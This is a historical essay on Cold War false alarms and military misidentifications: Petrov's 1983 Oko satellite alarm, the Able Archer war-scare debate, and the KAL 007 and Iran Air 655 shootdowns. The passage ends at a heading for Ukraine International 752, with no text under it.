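Oko was not very reliable. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The military formally accepted the system in December 1982, although Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that it was not fully ready. Of the two satellites launched in 1983 before the alarm, one never reached its working orbit and the other destroyed itself in August.

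The view from the side also had a weakness that nobody had foreseen. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that the sun was directly beyond Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana as seen from Cosmos 1382, the satellite on watch. They guess that there were high clouds over Malmstrom. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, and the designers had expected the long, slanting path through the atmosphere to absorb much of the light heading toward the satellite. But high clouds have less air above them, and near the autumn equinox the angles let them reflect sunlight like mirrors. Each bright patch looked like missile exhaust to the infrared sensor, and the computer counted more launches as different clouds caught the light.

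In 1984 the Soviet Union placed another Oko satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic. Forden and his co-authors think it did this so that at least one satellite always had a view free of reflections. The new satellite also protected the system against the loss of others, which may have been reason enough to add it. But it used the same kind of sensor, so it offered less protection than a radar would against a fault in the image-processing software.

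### Petrov's report

The satellites sent their images to Serpukhov-15, a control center about 70 km southwest of Moscow. The duty officer that night was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, deputy head of the department responsible for the warning software. He spent most of his time improving that software and took regular 12-hour shifts in the control room, so he probably knew better than most officers how the software could go wrong.

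The computer first reported a single launch. Within a few minutes it had reported five, and the warning changed to "missile attack". Petrov recalled in an interview carried by the Sun Journal that about 120 technicians and officers jumped up and looked at him, and that he shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get on with their work. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction.

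The satellites also carried smaller telescopes that sent pictures directly to the operators. None of the operators saw a launch. The pictures came from the same satellite system that had raised the alarm, but the operators could judge them without the computer, so the pictures were a useful check on the part that had failed. Petrov called the command center of the early-warning army, the next level up, and reported that the alarm was false.

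According to Podvig, Petrov had three reasons besides the pictures to doubt the alarm. He thought a surprise attack unlikely even in such a tense year, he expected a real attack to involve far more than a handful of missiles, and he knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened. He also told RFE/RL that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". Physics Today notes that ground radar showed nothing either, but this could not have helped him at first, because Soviet radars gave at most about 15 minutes of warning and would have shown nothing in the first few minutes of a real attack.

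Suppose Petrov put the odds of an American attack that night at 1 to 10,000, and thought that a system this new would give a false alarm on one night in 100. If the system was certain to detect a real attack, an alarm would raise the odds to about 1 to 100. Suppose also that half of all false alarms would show five missiles or fewer, while a real attack would look that small only once in 50 times. A count of five or fewer would then lower the odds to 1 to 2,500. In a worse crisis, with odds of 1 to 100 before the alarm, the same evidence would leave them at 1 to 25.

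If Petrov was right that an American attack would be massive, the small number of missiles was a good reason to doubt the alarm, even in a crisis. An officer who expected the Americans to begin with a few missiles aimed at the leadership would have found the small number much less reassuring.

### How far the alarm went

Popular accounts credit Petrov with keeping a computer error from starting a nuclear war. *The Man Who Saved the World*, published by NTI, an organization that works to reduce nuclear risks, says he acted "despite protocol and pressure to act quickly" and may have prevented all-out war. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) gives a similar account.

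Some of Petrov's superiors and colleagues remembered the night differently from him, and their accounts also contradict one another. Several of their recollections appear in *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility") (Поздеев, 2019), a Russian volume honoring General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the missile-defense and space-defense forces. Nikolai Sobinov commanded Petrov's unit. At the inquiry, Yevgeny Gavrilin represented the directorate that had ordered the system.

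| Account | How far the alarm went |
|---|---|
| Votintsev | Petrov stopped it from leaving the satellite control center |
| Sobinov | It reached the command post of the early-warning system, and Petrov then reported that it was false |
| Gavrilin | It stayed inside the warning system and never reached the country's main command posts |
| Podvig | It probably went automatically all the way to the General Staff |

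Petrov's recollections give Podvig's version some support. Forden and colleagues infer from them that the General Staff may have been calling him for more information, which it would have had no reason to do if it had heard nothing.

Votintsev's version is the most flattering to Petrov and probably the least reliable, since he wrongly dates the alarm to July. Sobinov reached the control center soon after Petrov's report, and his account, though limited, is consistent with Podvig's. The alarm therefore probably went out from Serpukhov-15 before anyone there had decided whether it was real. It is still unclear whether it reached the General Staff.

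Sobinov also contradicts the claim that Petrov broke the rules. He says he told Votintsev that night that Petrov and his crew had acted correctly and according to their instructions. Sobinov had a reason to play the story down, because he regarded Petrov's fame in the West as propaganda about a Russian military threat. But reporting an alarm as false was part of a duty officer's job, and Petrov did not have to disobey anyone to do it.

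### What would have happened without him

Petrov had no authority to launch anything. Above his control center were the command centers of the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff, and only the General Staff's could start the procedure for a nuclear response. In an article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Podvig called it "certain" that someone at these levels would have recognized the alarm as false. In his 2025 paper he says only that this was likely. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because nobody knows what the officers above Petrov would have done if he had confirmed the attack. They could, however, have checked the alarm against radar about halfway through the missiles' supposed flight.

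Even if every level had made the same mistake, standard procedure would have allowed the leadership to issue only the preliminary command, which was not a launch order. The Soviet Union was beginning to prepare for launching its missiles before an attack had ended, but Podvig says that even this plan required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil first. If Bruce Blair was right that launch on warning had become central to Soviet strategy, a confirmed alarm would have been more dangerous than Podvig allows, though the leaders would still have had to agree to act on a report of five missiles.

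Podvig finds no evidence that the General Staff was preparing to treat the alarm as real. Petrov's call prevented a war only if, without it, officers at several command centers would have missed the error and the leaders would then have departed from their own procedure. That is possible but very unlikely.

None of this makes Petrov's decision less admirable. Oko's designers were proud that a computer, not a person, judged whether there had been a launch, so he was contradicting the part of the system they trusted most. He also could not know how his superiors would respond to a confirmed alarm. In a 2004 interview quoted by Russia Matters, Petrov said that foreigners "tend to exaggerate my heroism".

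### An inquiry known from memoirs

The best physical evidence about the alarm is the satellites' orbits, which other countries could track. The orbits show which satellites were working and when the extra one arrived in 1984. Almost everything known about what happened inside Serpukhov-15 comes from interviews and memoirs recorded years later, when Petrov was already becoming famous.

The date of the alarm is not entirely certain. Votintsev and one semi-official history place it in July, while Petrov and Sobinov say September. The reflection that Forden and his co-authors describe could only have happened near the equinox, which favors September if their explanation is right.

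The military set up a high-level commission after the alarm. Gavrilin describes three days and nights of argument at Serpukhov. Votintsev and his officers blamed the equipment and its designers, while the designers' representatives tried to blame the crew. Gavrilin argued that the error occurred as the satellite's field of view crossed the boundary between sunlight and shadow, much as a driver is briefly dazzled on leaving a tunnel. He wanted engineers to collect data on these crossings and adapt the software to them. Votintsev reluctantly agreed, and they signed after a few more small changes to the wording.

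In his memoir, Votintsev instead blames software that was not ready for increased solar activity. His explanation, Gavrilin's and the one involving reflection off clouds all combine unusual light with a program that could not handle it, so the general cause is fairly clear even though the details are not.

Petrov believed the investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat. Gavrilin's description of the designers gives this some support, but Sobinov recalled no reproaches from Votintsev, who later praised Petrov's competence. Petrov said his superiors first praised him and promised a reward, then reprimanded him over paperwork and moved him to another post.

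### Earlier Soviet errors

Podvig's view that higher command centers would have caught the mistake is more plausible because they had dealt with false alarms before. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar unit in the east of the country demonstrated the system to a visiting senior Communist Party official by running its main computer in training mode, without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command center, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army canceled it about seven minutes before the missiles were supposed to land.

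The 1983 alarm was very similar to NORAD's simulated attack of November 1979. The 1979 incident only partly supports Podvig, because the commander who had started the training program knew what it was, whereas nobody at Serpukhov-15 in 1983 could explain what the satellite had detected.

According to *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list published by GlobalSecurity, a second error that year occurred on 30 July 1978, when China test-fired a missile into its own Taklamakan Desert and the radar system near Irkutsk reported an attack on the Soviet Union. The program corrected itself after 25 seconds. To save computer memory, its programmers had stored a simplified outline of Soviet territory that did not match the actual border. The list gives no source for this episode, so the episode is less certain than the other two.

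In March 1979 the system treated a calibration track, the simulated path of an American missile, as real. According to the same list, the crew had been testing a backup computer and switched it to live operation without waiting for confirmation that the test track was off. Podvig says neither this alarm nor the one in January 1978 activated the retaliation procedure.

He also describes an incident in the mid-1970s, when a technical fault automatically sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centers of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. This was a mistaken order rather than a false alarm, because it did not report an attack. All the centers recognized the mistake and ignored the order except one, a division-level center that put its unit on alert.

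A single unit going on alert was not very dangerous, and the crews at the other centers showed impressive judgment. But when a fault reaches thirty centers at once, any of the thirty crews could be misled by it. If each crew independently had a 29 in 30 chance of recognizing the error, all thirty would recognize it only a little more than a third of the time.

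## Able Archer and the dispute over Soviet fear of attack, November 1983

Able Archer was NATO's annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise came about six weeks after Petrov's alarm. Some historians think Soviet leaders believed it was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first, while others think they hardly noticed it. Nobody has found a technical false alarm from those days, so the dispute is about how Soviet officials interpreted NATO's real activities.

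### What NATO rehearsed

Able Archer was a command post exercise, in which headquarters staff mostly send one another messages about imaginary forces. The historian Simon Miles describes the script in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), his study of Warsaw Pact archives. In the script, proxy wars in Iran, Syria and Yemen draw in the superpowers, and on 4 November the Soviet army invades West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO fires nuclear weapons at East European cities and, when that does not stop the advance, launches an all-out attack.

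According to a British summary from March 1984, republished by the National Security Archive, the 1983 exercise used substantially changed procedures and message formats for the move from conventional to nuclear war, and NATO headquarters sent more messages to subordinate units. Earlier exercises had started with NATO already at General Alert, but in 1983 preliminary messages took the imaginary forces from normal readiness through each stage of alert, as in a real mobilization.

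Most accounts date the exercise from 2 to 11 November. Nate Jones and Gordon Barrass disagree about the start date in *War Scare*, an exchange of letters (Jones and Barrass, 2017). Jones, who edited a collection of documents on Able Archer, cites a US Air Force report showing that it began on 7 November. He thinks the earlier dates come from the script's backstory. Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, prefers 2 November because some Soviet forces went on higher alert that day. But that uses the Soviet reaction to date the exercise. If Jones is right, the Soviet alert began five days before the exercise, so it was a response to advance knowledge of the exercise or to something else.

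Popular accounts of Able Archer also include details from other exercises. Kaplan (2021), in *Apocalypse Averted*, describes transport planes bringing 19,000 soldiers from the United States for Able Archer. The soldiers probably came for Reforger, a troop movement earlier in the same autumn series of exercises.

### RYaN and its indicators

Since about 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, had been looking for signs of a surprise attack under a project called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Preparations for a nuclear war should leave traces, so the Warsaw Pact's intelligence services drew up a list of what to look for, including unusually full parking lots, officials abruptly leaving dinners, large blood drives, museums moving their collections and the mass slaughter of livestock.

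In February 1983 KGB headquarters told its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, says the orders described NATO's nuclear consultations as a probable step in immediate preparation for an attack. NATO rehearsed those consultations in Able Archer.

A long list of indicators produces alarming reports even in peacetime. The final version of the list had 292 indicators. If each had a 5 percent chance of turning up in a peaceful fortnight, Moscow should have expected about 15 positive reports in that time. If officers searched harder because headquarters praised those who found something, the rate might rise to 10 percent and the number of reports to 29. An analyst who didn't allow for the extra searching would think that Western preparations had doubled.

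Something like this happened in the KGB's London station. One officer sent Moscow a local appeal for blood donors, and headquarters singled it out for praise. In March 1984 the station sent a British newspaper's story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report. The station's reports usually gave no specific source and little context, so readers in Moscow could not easily tell a newspaper story from an agent's report. The Board, a panel that advised the President on intelligence, called this a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which anxious leaders asked for more reports and the reports made them more anxious. However, the best-documented examples come from several months after Able Archer.

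### The evidence for a war scare

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, was the first to connect the exercise with Soviet fear of attack. He recalled an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. He concluded that Moscow thought the countdown to a nuclear strike might have begun.

American intelligence had separate evidence from intercepted Soviet military communications. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe in 1983, described it in a January 1989 memorandum, which State Department historians published in 2021 in an *Editorial Note*. On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany received orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness. If the order applied to every regiment, at least 108 aircraft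 were on alert. One squadron asked to leave off a jamming pod because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts guessed that its crews were loading a set of wartime weapons they had never loaded before.

The Soviet 4th Air Army, based in Poland, was on alert too. According to an American intelligence report, its alert measures "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Soviet air units facing NATO's central region stopped flying for about a week, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.

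Perroots's commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether American forces should raise their readiness. Perroots thought the Soviets were probably reacting to the exercise and advised him to wait, because there was too little evidence to justify an alert. Kaplan credits Perroots with reading the Soviet moves correctly and preventing a possible war. But Perroots had seen only the report on East Germany when he gave this advice. The report on the 4th Air Army did not arrive until 2 December, and he later wrote that he did not know what he would have advised if he had seen both.

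Perroots's memorandum prompted the Board's investigation, which involved more than 75 interviews and hundreds of documents. The Board had "little doubt" that the exercise had worried the Soviets, but found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge". In the best-known sentence of its report, the Board wrote that the United States may have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" in 1983. The Board was describing the whole year, though the National Security Archive applies the phrase to Able Archer.

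The Board was most critical of two 1984 intelligence estimates that confidently treated Soviet talk of war as propaganda. It accepted that propaganda might have seemed the most likely explanation at the time. But dismissing a real fear of attack would have been far more dangerous than taking propaganda seriously, so it thought the analysts should have presented both possibilities and the consequences of wrongly rejecting each. This is a good argument even if the estimates were right about what Soviet leaders believed.

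### The evidence against

Miles found that RYaN was still a research project in November 1983. It belonged to a KGB institute that was trying to build a computer system to weigh the indicators. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told East German colleagues that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The services did not settle the list of indicators until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, thought the project a waste of time.

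This is strong evidence that no Soviet leader would have started a war on the basis of RYaN. The system could still have had influence while unfinished, because KGB stations were already sending in reports before anyone had worked out how to evaluate them, and those reports could have alarmed the people who read them. However, Gordievsky said that the London officers working on RYaN did not believe an attack was coming.

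Warsaw Pact military reports on the exercise were calm in tone. In mid-September, East Germany's defense minister wrote to the country's leader, Erich Honecker, that it would go much as in previous years. That shows what East Germany expected, but not how anyone reacted in November. A Czechoslovak report written afterwards is better evidence of the reaction, and it gave Able Archer little more than a page.

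The Soviets also had ways to check what NATO was doing. A General Staff officer, Geli Batenin, recalled that they listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognize a real order. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no preparations for war. (Jones points out that Rupp has also described the Soviets as "completely convinced" that the exercise was a cover for a strike.)

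The Soviet leadership does not seem to have treated the week as a crisis. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had called an emergency meeting in September after the Korean airliner was shot down. Its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said it never discussed the exercise. The party's leader, Yuri Andropov, was seriously ill and working from his sickbed, but his security staff recalled no emergency visits. Several senior officers later denied having expected an attack. The Politburo's agenda is harder to dismiss than these denials, since Soviet generals had reasons not to admit to panic, just as Gordievsky had reasons to emphasize the value of his information.

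Miles's argument from the timing of the alert is weaker. He says the Soviets ended it on 9 November, just as the exercise's script moved to nuclear use, which would have been a strange time to relax if they feared a real strike. But elsewhere in the article he dates the nuclear part to 7–11 November, and the Board found only that the alert had evidently ended by 11 November.

The 2021 release also led to a dispute about whether Soviet crews had loaded nuclear bombs. Kaplan says they did. Miles replies in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021) that the intelligence does not prove it, and he is right, because "preparations" could mean several things. Nuclear weapons may still have been moved, since the Board lists helicopters taking them from storage to the units that would use them, although censors removed much of the surrounding text. The 4th Air Army had also practiced faster loading in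 October, so some of the November activity may have been a continuation of that training.

Other historians share Miles's skepticism. Miles reports that Vojtech Mastny and Mark Kramer both used Eastern sources to challenge the idea of a near disaster. Kramer thinks that KGB officers passed on unfounded rumors about the exercise and that Gordievsky misinterpreted them. Barrass accepts that many Soviet people were frightened but thinks that neither Andropov nor the defense minister nor the General Staff expected a first strike. He thinks they would have expected one to begin with Pershing II missiles, which did not become operational in West Germany until December.

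### Fear of war, fear of the exercise and plans to strike

Writers on 1983 often treat three separate claims as one: that Soviet leaders feared war in general, that they feared the Able Archer exercise in particular, and that they came close to attacking first.

There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared war in general. In June 1983 Andropov warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman that war could come "through miscalculation". But in 1981 he had told the head of East Germany's security service that the Americans were preparing for a war they were not willing to start. Some of the public alarm was deliberate. Andrei Aleksandrov-Agentov, a senior Kremlin foreign policy aide, later admitted that "we scared our own people".

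It is less clear that Soviet leaders feared Able Archer. The chief of the Soviet Air Forces, Marshal Kutakhov, ordered the 4th Air Army's alert, so at least one senior commander took the exercise seriously. But the alert doesn't show that he thought an attack was likely. Soviet war planners assumed that NATO might attack under cover of a large exercise, and arming some aircraft was an easy precaution. The State Department's historians concluded that the Soviet motive "remains unclear on the basis of the available evidence".

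There is almost no evidence that the Soviet Union came close to striking first. The Board wrote that some forces were preparing "to preempt or counterattack", but only the former would have meant striking first, and armed fighter-bombers could have done either. Some missile units also raised their alert level, but their commanders told them it was because of the national holiday on 7 November. In its reply to Perroots, the CIA noted that no other Soviet strategic forces had gone to a comparable state of alert.

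Documents released later have not settled the dispute. In 2024 an American appeals court upheld the CIA's refusal to release Perroots's original memorandum, and the State Department then deleted 15 pages on Able Archer from its published history. The National Security Archive republished them in November 2025, along with a CIA report that reached no conclusion on how far the war scare was real. The Archive also highlighted a Soviet military article of February 1984, which said that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from preparations for an attack. The article supports the view that there was a general fear, but it covered the whole year's exercises rather than Able Archer alone.

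President Reagan thought the Soviet fear of attack was real. On 18 November he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should tell them nobody intended to attack them. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, points out that a crisis can change what leaders believe even if they have misunderstood the crisis.

### If the September alarm had come in November

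Torigian also asks how much "kindling" there was in 1983 and how strong a "match" Able Archer was. The exercise was familiar, so Moscow's calm reaction to it is little evidence of how it would have reacted to something worse. A satellite report of American missiles would have been a much stronger match. Many people find 1983 frightening because a false report of this kind and the exercise came so close together.

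The same error probably could not have happened in November, well after the equinox, but a different fault could have produced a similar alarm.

With the figures used earlier for Petrov's decision, an alarm showing five missiles or fewer multiplies the odds of an attack by only four. It would have brought an officer to even odds only if that officer already put the chance of an attack at one in five, and nothing suggests that anyone in the General Staff did. Officers could then have checked the alarm against radar. If the radars would miss only one real attack in 100, seeing nothing on them would lower even odds to 1 to 100.

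A false alarm showing hundreds of missiles, like the one at NORAD in 1979, would have been more dangerous. With the same figures, it would have multiplied an officer's odds of an attack by about 200. If the exercise had led him to put those odds at 1 to 100, he would then have thought an attack twice as likely as not, at least until the radars had time to detect something. Soviet access to NATO's release network would have been only a partial check, because American missiles in Montana did not depend on NATO's orders.

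Miles argues that the General Staff did not expect an attack, because it quickly accepted Petrov's report. This would be useful evidence, but it is unclear whether the September alarm reached the General Staff, and the alarm came before Soviet aircraft went on alert.

An alarm in November would most likely have led to more precautions, possibly including the preliminary command, which would not have launched anything. Striking first would have been a much bigger step. The CIA report released in 2025 describes Soviet doctrine as having "a strong bias for preemption" once NATO's use of nuclear weapons seemed imminent, so leaders who believed the alarm might not have waited for explosions. But they would have had to believe it first, and Andropov's illness would have made a quick decision harder.

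American forces would probably have reacted too slowly to make a false missile alarm seem more convincing. Such an alarm would have lasted minutes, and the American warning system took about a week to register the halt in Soviet flying.

Perroots worried about what would have happened, even without a satellite failure, if the United States had begun readying its forces in response to the Soviet alert. According to Gordievsky, analysts in Moscow expected a Western attack to begin from the stage of alert that NATO was simulating. If Perroots had advised Minter to raise readiness, those analysts would have seen real American aircraft preparing for combat while NATO was simulating that stage.

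## Airliners shot down under military tension, 1983 to 2020

None of the false alarms described so far led anyone to launch a missile. But three times between 1983 and 2020, air defense crews who already feared an attack mistook an airliner for a military threat and shot it down. A Soviet fighter killed 269 people aboard Korean Air Lines flight 007, an American cruiser killed 290 aboard Iran Air flight 655, and an Iranian missile battery killed 176 aboard Ukraine International Airlines flight 752.

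### Korean Air Lines 007, 1 September 1983

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, investigated the Korean flight twice. Soviet divers recovered the flight recorders in 1983, but ICAO did not receive the tapes until January 1993. The second inquiry, published as *Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation* (1993), therefore drew on much better evidence.

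The Boeing 747 left Anchorage for Seoul, turned to a compass heading of about 245 degrees, and held it for more than five hours. Its autopilot should have been following a programmed route. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007* explains that the navigation system could take control only within 7.5 miles of that route, and that the autopilot kept flying the old heading until then. ICAO concluded that the crew had either left the autopilot in heading mode or switched it to navigation mode when the plane was already too far from the route. The displays may not have shown clearly which mode was active.

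The other instruments made the mistake easy to miss. The navigation system counted a waypoint as passed when the plane drew level with it, no matter how far off to one side the plane was, and its time estimates looked normal. The distance readings were only slightly wrong at first. According to ICAO's figures, a plane 50 miles off course on a 300-mile leg would have shown an error of only 4 miles.

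An American RC-135 reconnaissance plane was flying northeast of the Kamchatka Peninsula as the airliner approached. The two came no closer than 75 nautical miles, but Soviet radar operators plotted a single track. Its behavior resembled that of earlier American intruders, so they assumed it was the RC-135. When they lost contact at 16:37 UTC, the plotters drew a curve to the south because previous intruders had turned that way. Controllers sent fighters after it. The airliner was still flying southwest, according to ICAO, and the fighters never caught it.

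Soviet officers had other reasons to be nervous. ICAO records that Gennadi Osipovich, the pilot who later fired, told the newspaper *Izvestia* that American military aircraft had entered Soviet airspace in the Far East many times that year. In April, American naval aircraft had flown over Zeleny, a Soviet-held island in the Kurils, and later accounts say the officers who failed to stop them were reprimanded. This intruder had already escaped once that night, and a commander on Sakhalin Island who let it go would have had to explain a second escape.

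The track had been labeled as one unidentified aircraft on the Kamchatka plot, but it was labeled as one military aircraft on the Sakhalin plot. ICAO describes no new observation that would explain the change. Some officers still had doubts, but their checks could not resolve them. Someone suggested four vapor trails would mean an RC-135, but a 747 also has four engines. Osipovich queried the plane with the Soviet electronic identification system and got no reply, which he should have expected from any foreign aircraft. At 18:17 an officer suggested it might be a passenger plane. The order to destroy it stood, with the comment, "If there are no lights it cannot be a passenger."

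A minute later Osipovich reported that the plane's lights were on. Ground control then told him to flash his own lights, force the plane to land and fire a warning burst. The Korean crew gave no sign of noticing. Osipovich said he had no tracer rounds. Without them, the burst would have been nearly invisible at night, but Russian defense officials told ICAO that fighters routinely carried some.

At about the same time, the airliner climbed from 33,000 to 35,000 feet. Its crew had just been discussing a change of altitude with another Korean airliner, but the Soviet command took the climb for an evasive maneuver. At 18:22 the command again ordered the plane destroyed, because it was about to leave Soviet airspace. Osipovich fired two missiles about three minutes later. Nobody had tried to radio the airliner, and ICAO found that the Soviet command had not made exhaustive efforts to identify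 it.

Osipovich gave two accounts of what he saw. In 1991 he said he could not tell the type of aircraft and had no idea it carried passengers. In 1996 he said he had seen two rows of windows and knew it was a civilian Boeing, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Revisiting Korean Airlines Flight 007*. In the same interview he said he did not tell ground control because nobody asked. The later account is less flattering to him, which makes it somewhat more believable. But he also said the windows meant nothing to him because a civilian plane could easily be converted for military use. With that belief, almost nothing he saw could have given him a reason to question an attack order.

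### Iran Air 655, 3 July 1988

By 1988 the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. After an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* by mistake in May 1987, killing 37 sailors, the Navy told its captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, examined the Navy's shootdown of an Iranian airliner that year. Shortly before the shootdown, Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners also used, and American intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend.

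On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on a helicopter belonging to the cruiser USS *Vincennes*. The cruiser and another American ship opened fire on the boats at 06:43 UTC. Four minutes later an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The table compares the data from Aegis, the cruiser's radar and computer system, with what people did. Distances are in nautical miles, and some times are approximate.

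| Time (UTC) | What Aegis recorded | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New aircraft 47 miles away, sending a civilian code | An operator labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | An operator checked the airline schedule |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | *Vincennes* began radio warnings |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reported a military code and a possible F-14, and one of the ship's two main guns jammed |
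| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | *Vincennes* told the regional commander it would fire at 20 miles, and he agreed but ordered a warning first. An officer called out that it might be an airliner, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain, Will Rogers, held his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | A nearby ship's captain judged the plane harmless, and soon afterwards a sailor on *Vincennes* began reporting that it was descending |
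| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Rogers turned the firing key and two missiles left the ship |

The missiles hit at 13,500 feet, just over seven minutes after the radar first detected the plane. Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds of that time, and for most of it he was directing the fight with the boats. To keep the remaining gun pointed at the boats, the ship turned so hard at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell off the desks.

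The schedule check failed partly because the flight was late, the room was dark and Dubai is in a different time zone, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-020-1*. After that, the military code contributed most to the misidentification. Aircraft answer radio queries with identification codes, and only military aircraft use the type called Mode II. The Airbus had no Mode II equipment. But the operator's device listened for replies at a fixed distance until he adjusted it by hand, and for about 90 seconds he left it set near the airport while the airliner flew away. Fogarty's team thought that a military aircraft on the ground had probably answered, and that unusual atmospheric conditions had carried its reply to the ship. The code appeared only once, and Aegis never attached it to the airliner.

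Before that reply, the aircraft was more likely to be an airliner than a fighter. Ten airline flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, while the US Department of Defense report lists eight F-14 patrols from there in roughly the previous week. The gun battle raised the chance that it was a fighter, because Iranian fighters had flown during a clash in April. The crew's experience may have misled them. In the previous month, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military planes and two were airliners. But ships challenged aircraft that looked suspicious, so these figures did not reflect overall traffic, which included more than 1,000 commercial flights across the Gulf every week.

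The airliner's silence was also weak evidence. About half of the warnings went out on a military frequency, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civilian one. The warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. In June a British Airways crew had obeyed an American challenge, turned, and nearly collided with another civilian plane.

### Why the crew reported a descent

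The reports of a descent came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a sailor who passed information about aircraft to the officers. His console should have shown him that the plane was climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist proposed that he had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. He was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking plane might well dive. This is a plausible interpretation, but the two specialists made it afterwards, and there are other explanations.

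Fogarty also suggested that the coordinator had read out distances that others took for altitudes, or had confused the two numbers on his display. The distance fell with each report, from 11 miles to 10 to 9, so either mistake could have made the aircraft seem to be diving.

A third explanation is that the crew used an outdated track number. *Vincennes* first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, but its number changed to 4131 within minutes. At 06:52 a console operator called up 4474 and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away at 11,900 feet. Later critics believe that this aircraft was descending, and argue that crew members who asked about 4474 heard its altitude instead of the airliner's. The speeds in the US Department of Defense report fit this theory. The other aircraft was flying at 448 knots, and *Vincennes* later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although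 Aegis had recorded only about 385. Fogarty ruled out a fault in the data link because no two aircraft had shared a number at the same time, but people could still have used the old number by mistake. However, the theory does not explain why a man who had the right altitude in front of him reported the wrong one.

Some of what the crew remembered happened after the attack. One supervisor remembered the plane at 7,800 feet, an altitude it passed 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell toward the sea.

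Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought that the last one "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that it alone had settled the matter. The timing supports Crowe, since the first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided, and *Vincennes* had already announced that it meant to fire. But Rogers had let the plane pass the 20-mile mark because it was not using a fighter's radar, so he had not fully made up his mind.

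### How another ship judged the same plane

The frigate USS *Sides* was about 18 miles from *Vincennes*. Its crew saw the plane climbing and read a civilian code, and two of them took it for a regular Iranian passenger flight. The frigate's captain, David Carlson, judged it harmless because it would not pass close to his ship, it was not using a fighter's radar, similar flights had been harmless, and even an F-14 had little ability to attack ships.

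Carlson had an easier job, because the plane was not heading for *Sides* and his ship was not in the gun battle. But *Vincennes* had just taken tactical command of *Sides*, and someone on *Vincennes* could still have asked the frigate's crew what they saw.

The cruiser's organization also made the mistake harder to catch. Its large screens could not show altitude, so officers had to read it from a small console display. For air defense, Rogers relied on one experienced officer, who was also handling radio reports and had left his usual post to a less experienced man. The experienced officer never checked his own readout and testified that he "reacted to people". A 1992 thesis included in The Black Vault's *shootdown iran air flight 655 july 3 1988* looks for the causes in organization and context, whereas earlier studies had concentrated on stress.

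### The dispute over responsibility

Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action, though he thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system. Crowe argued that Iran bore the main responsibility because its boats had started the fight and it had let an airliner fly into the fighting. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that Crowe's first public account described a plane diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its air corridor, while Fogarty found that it was slower, climbing and inside the corridor.

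John Barry and Roger Charles argued in *Newsweek* in 1992 that *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters. The inquiry's figures support them. The ship was about eight miles south of the airliner when the missiles hit, and the wreckage fell 6.5 miles east of Hengham, an Iranian island. That puts *Vincennes* roughly ten miles from the island, inside Iran's 12-mile limit, although the crew said in their warnings that the ship was in international waters. The ship was therefore partly responsible for the fight, which was a major reason an Iranian air attack seemed likely.

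### Ukraine International 752, 8 January 2020

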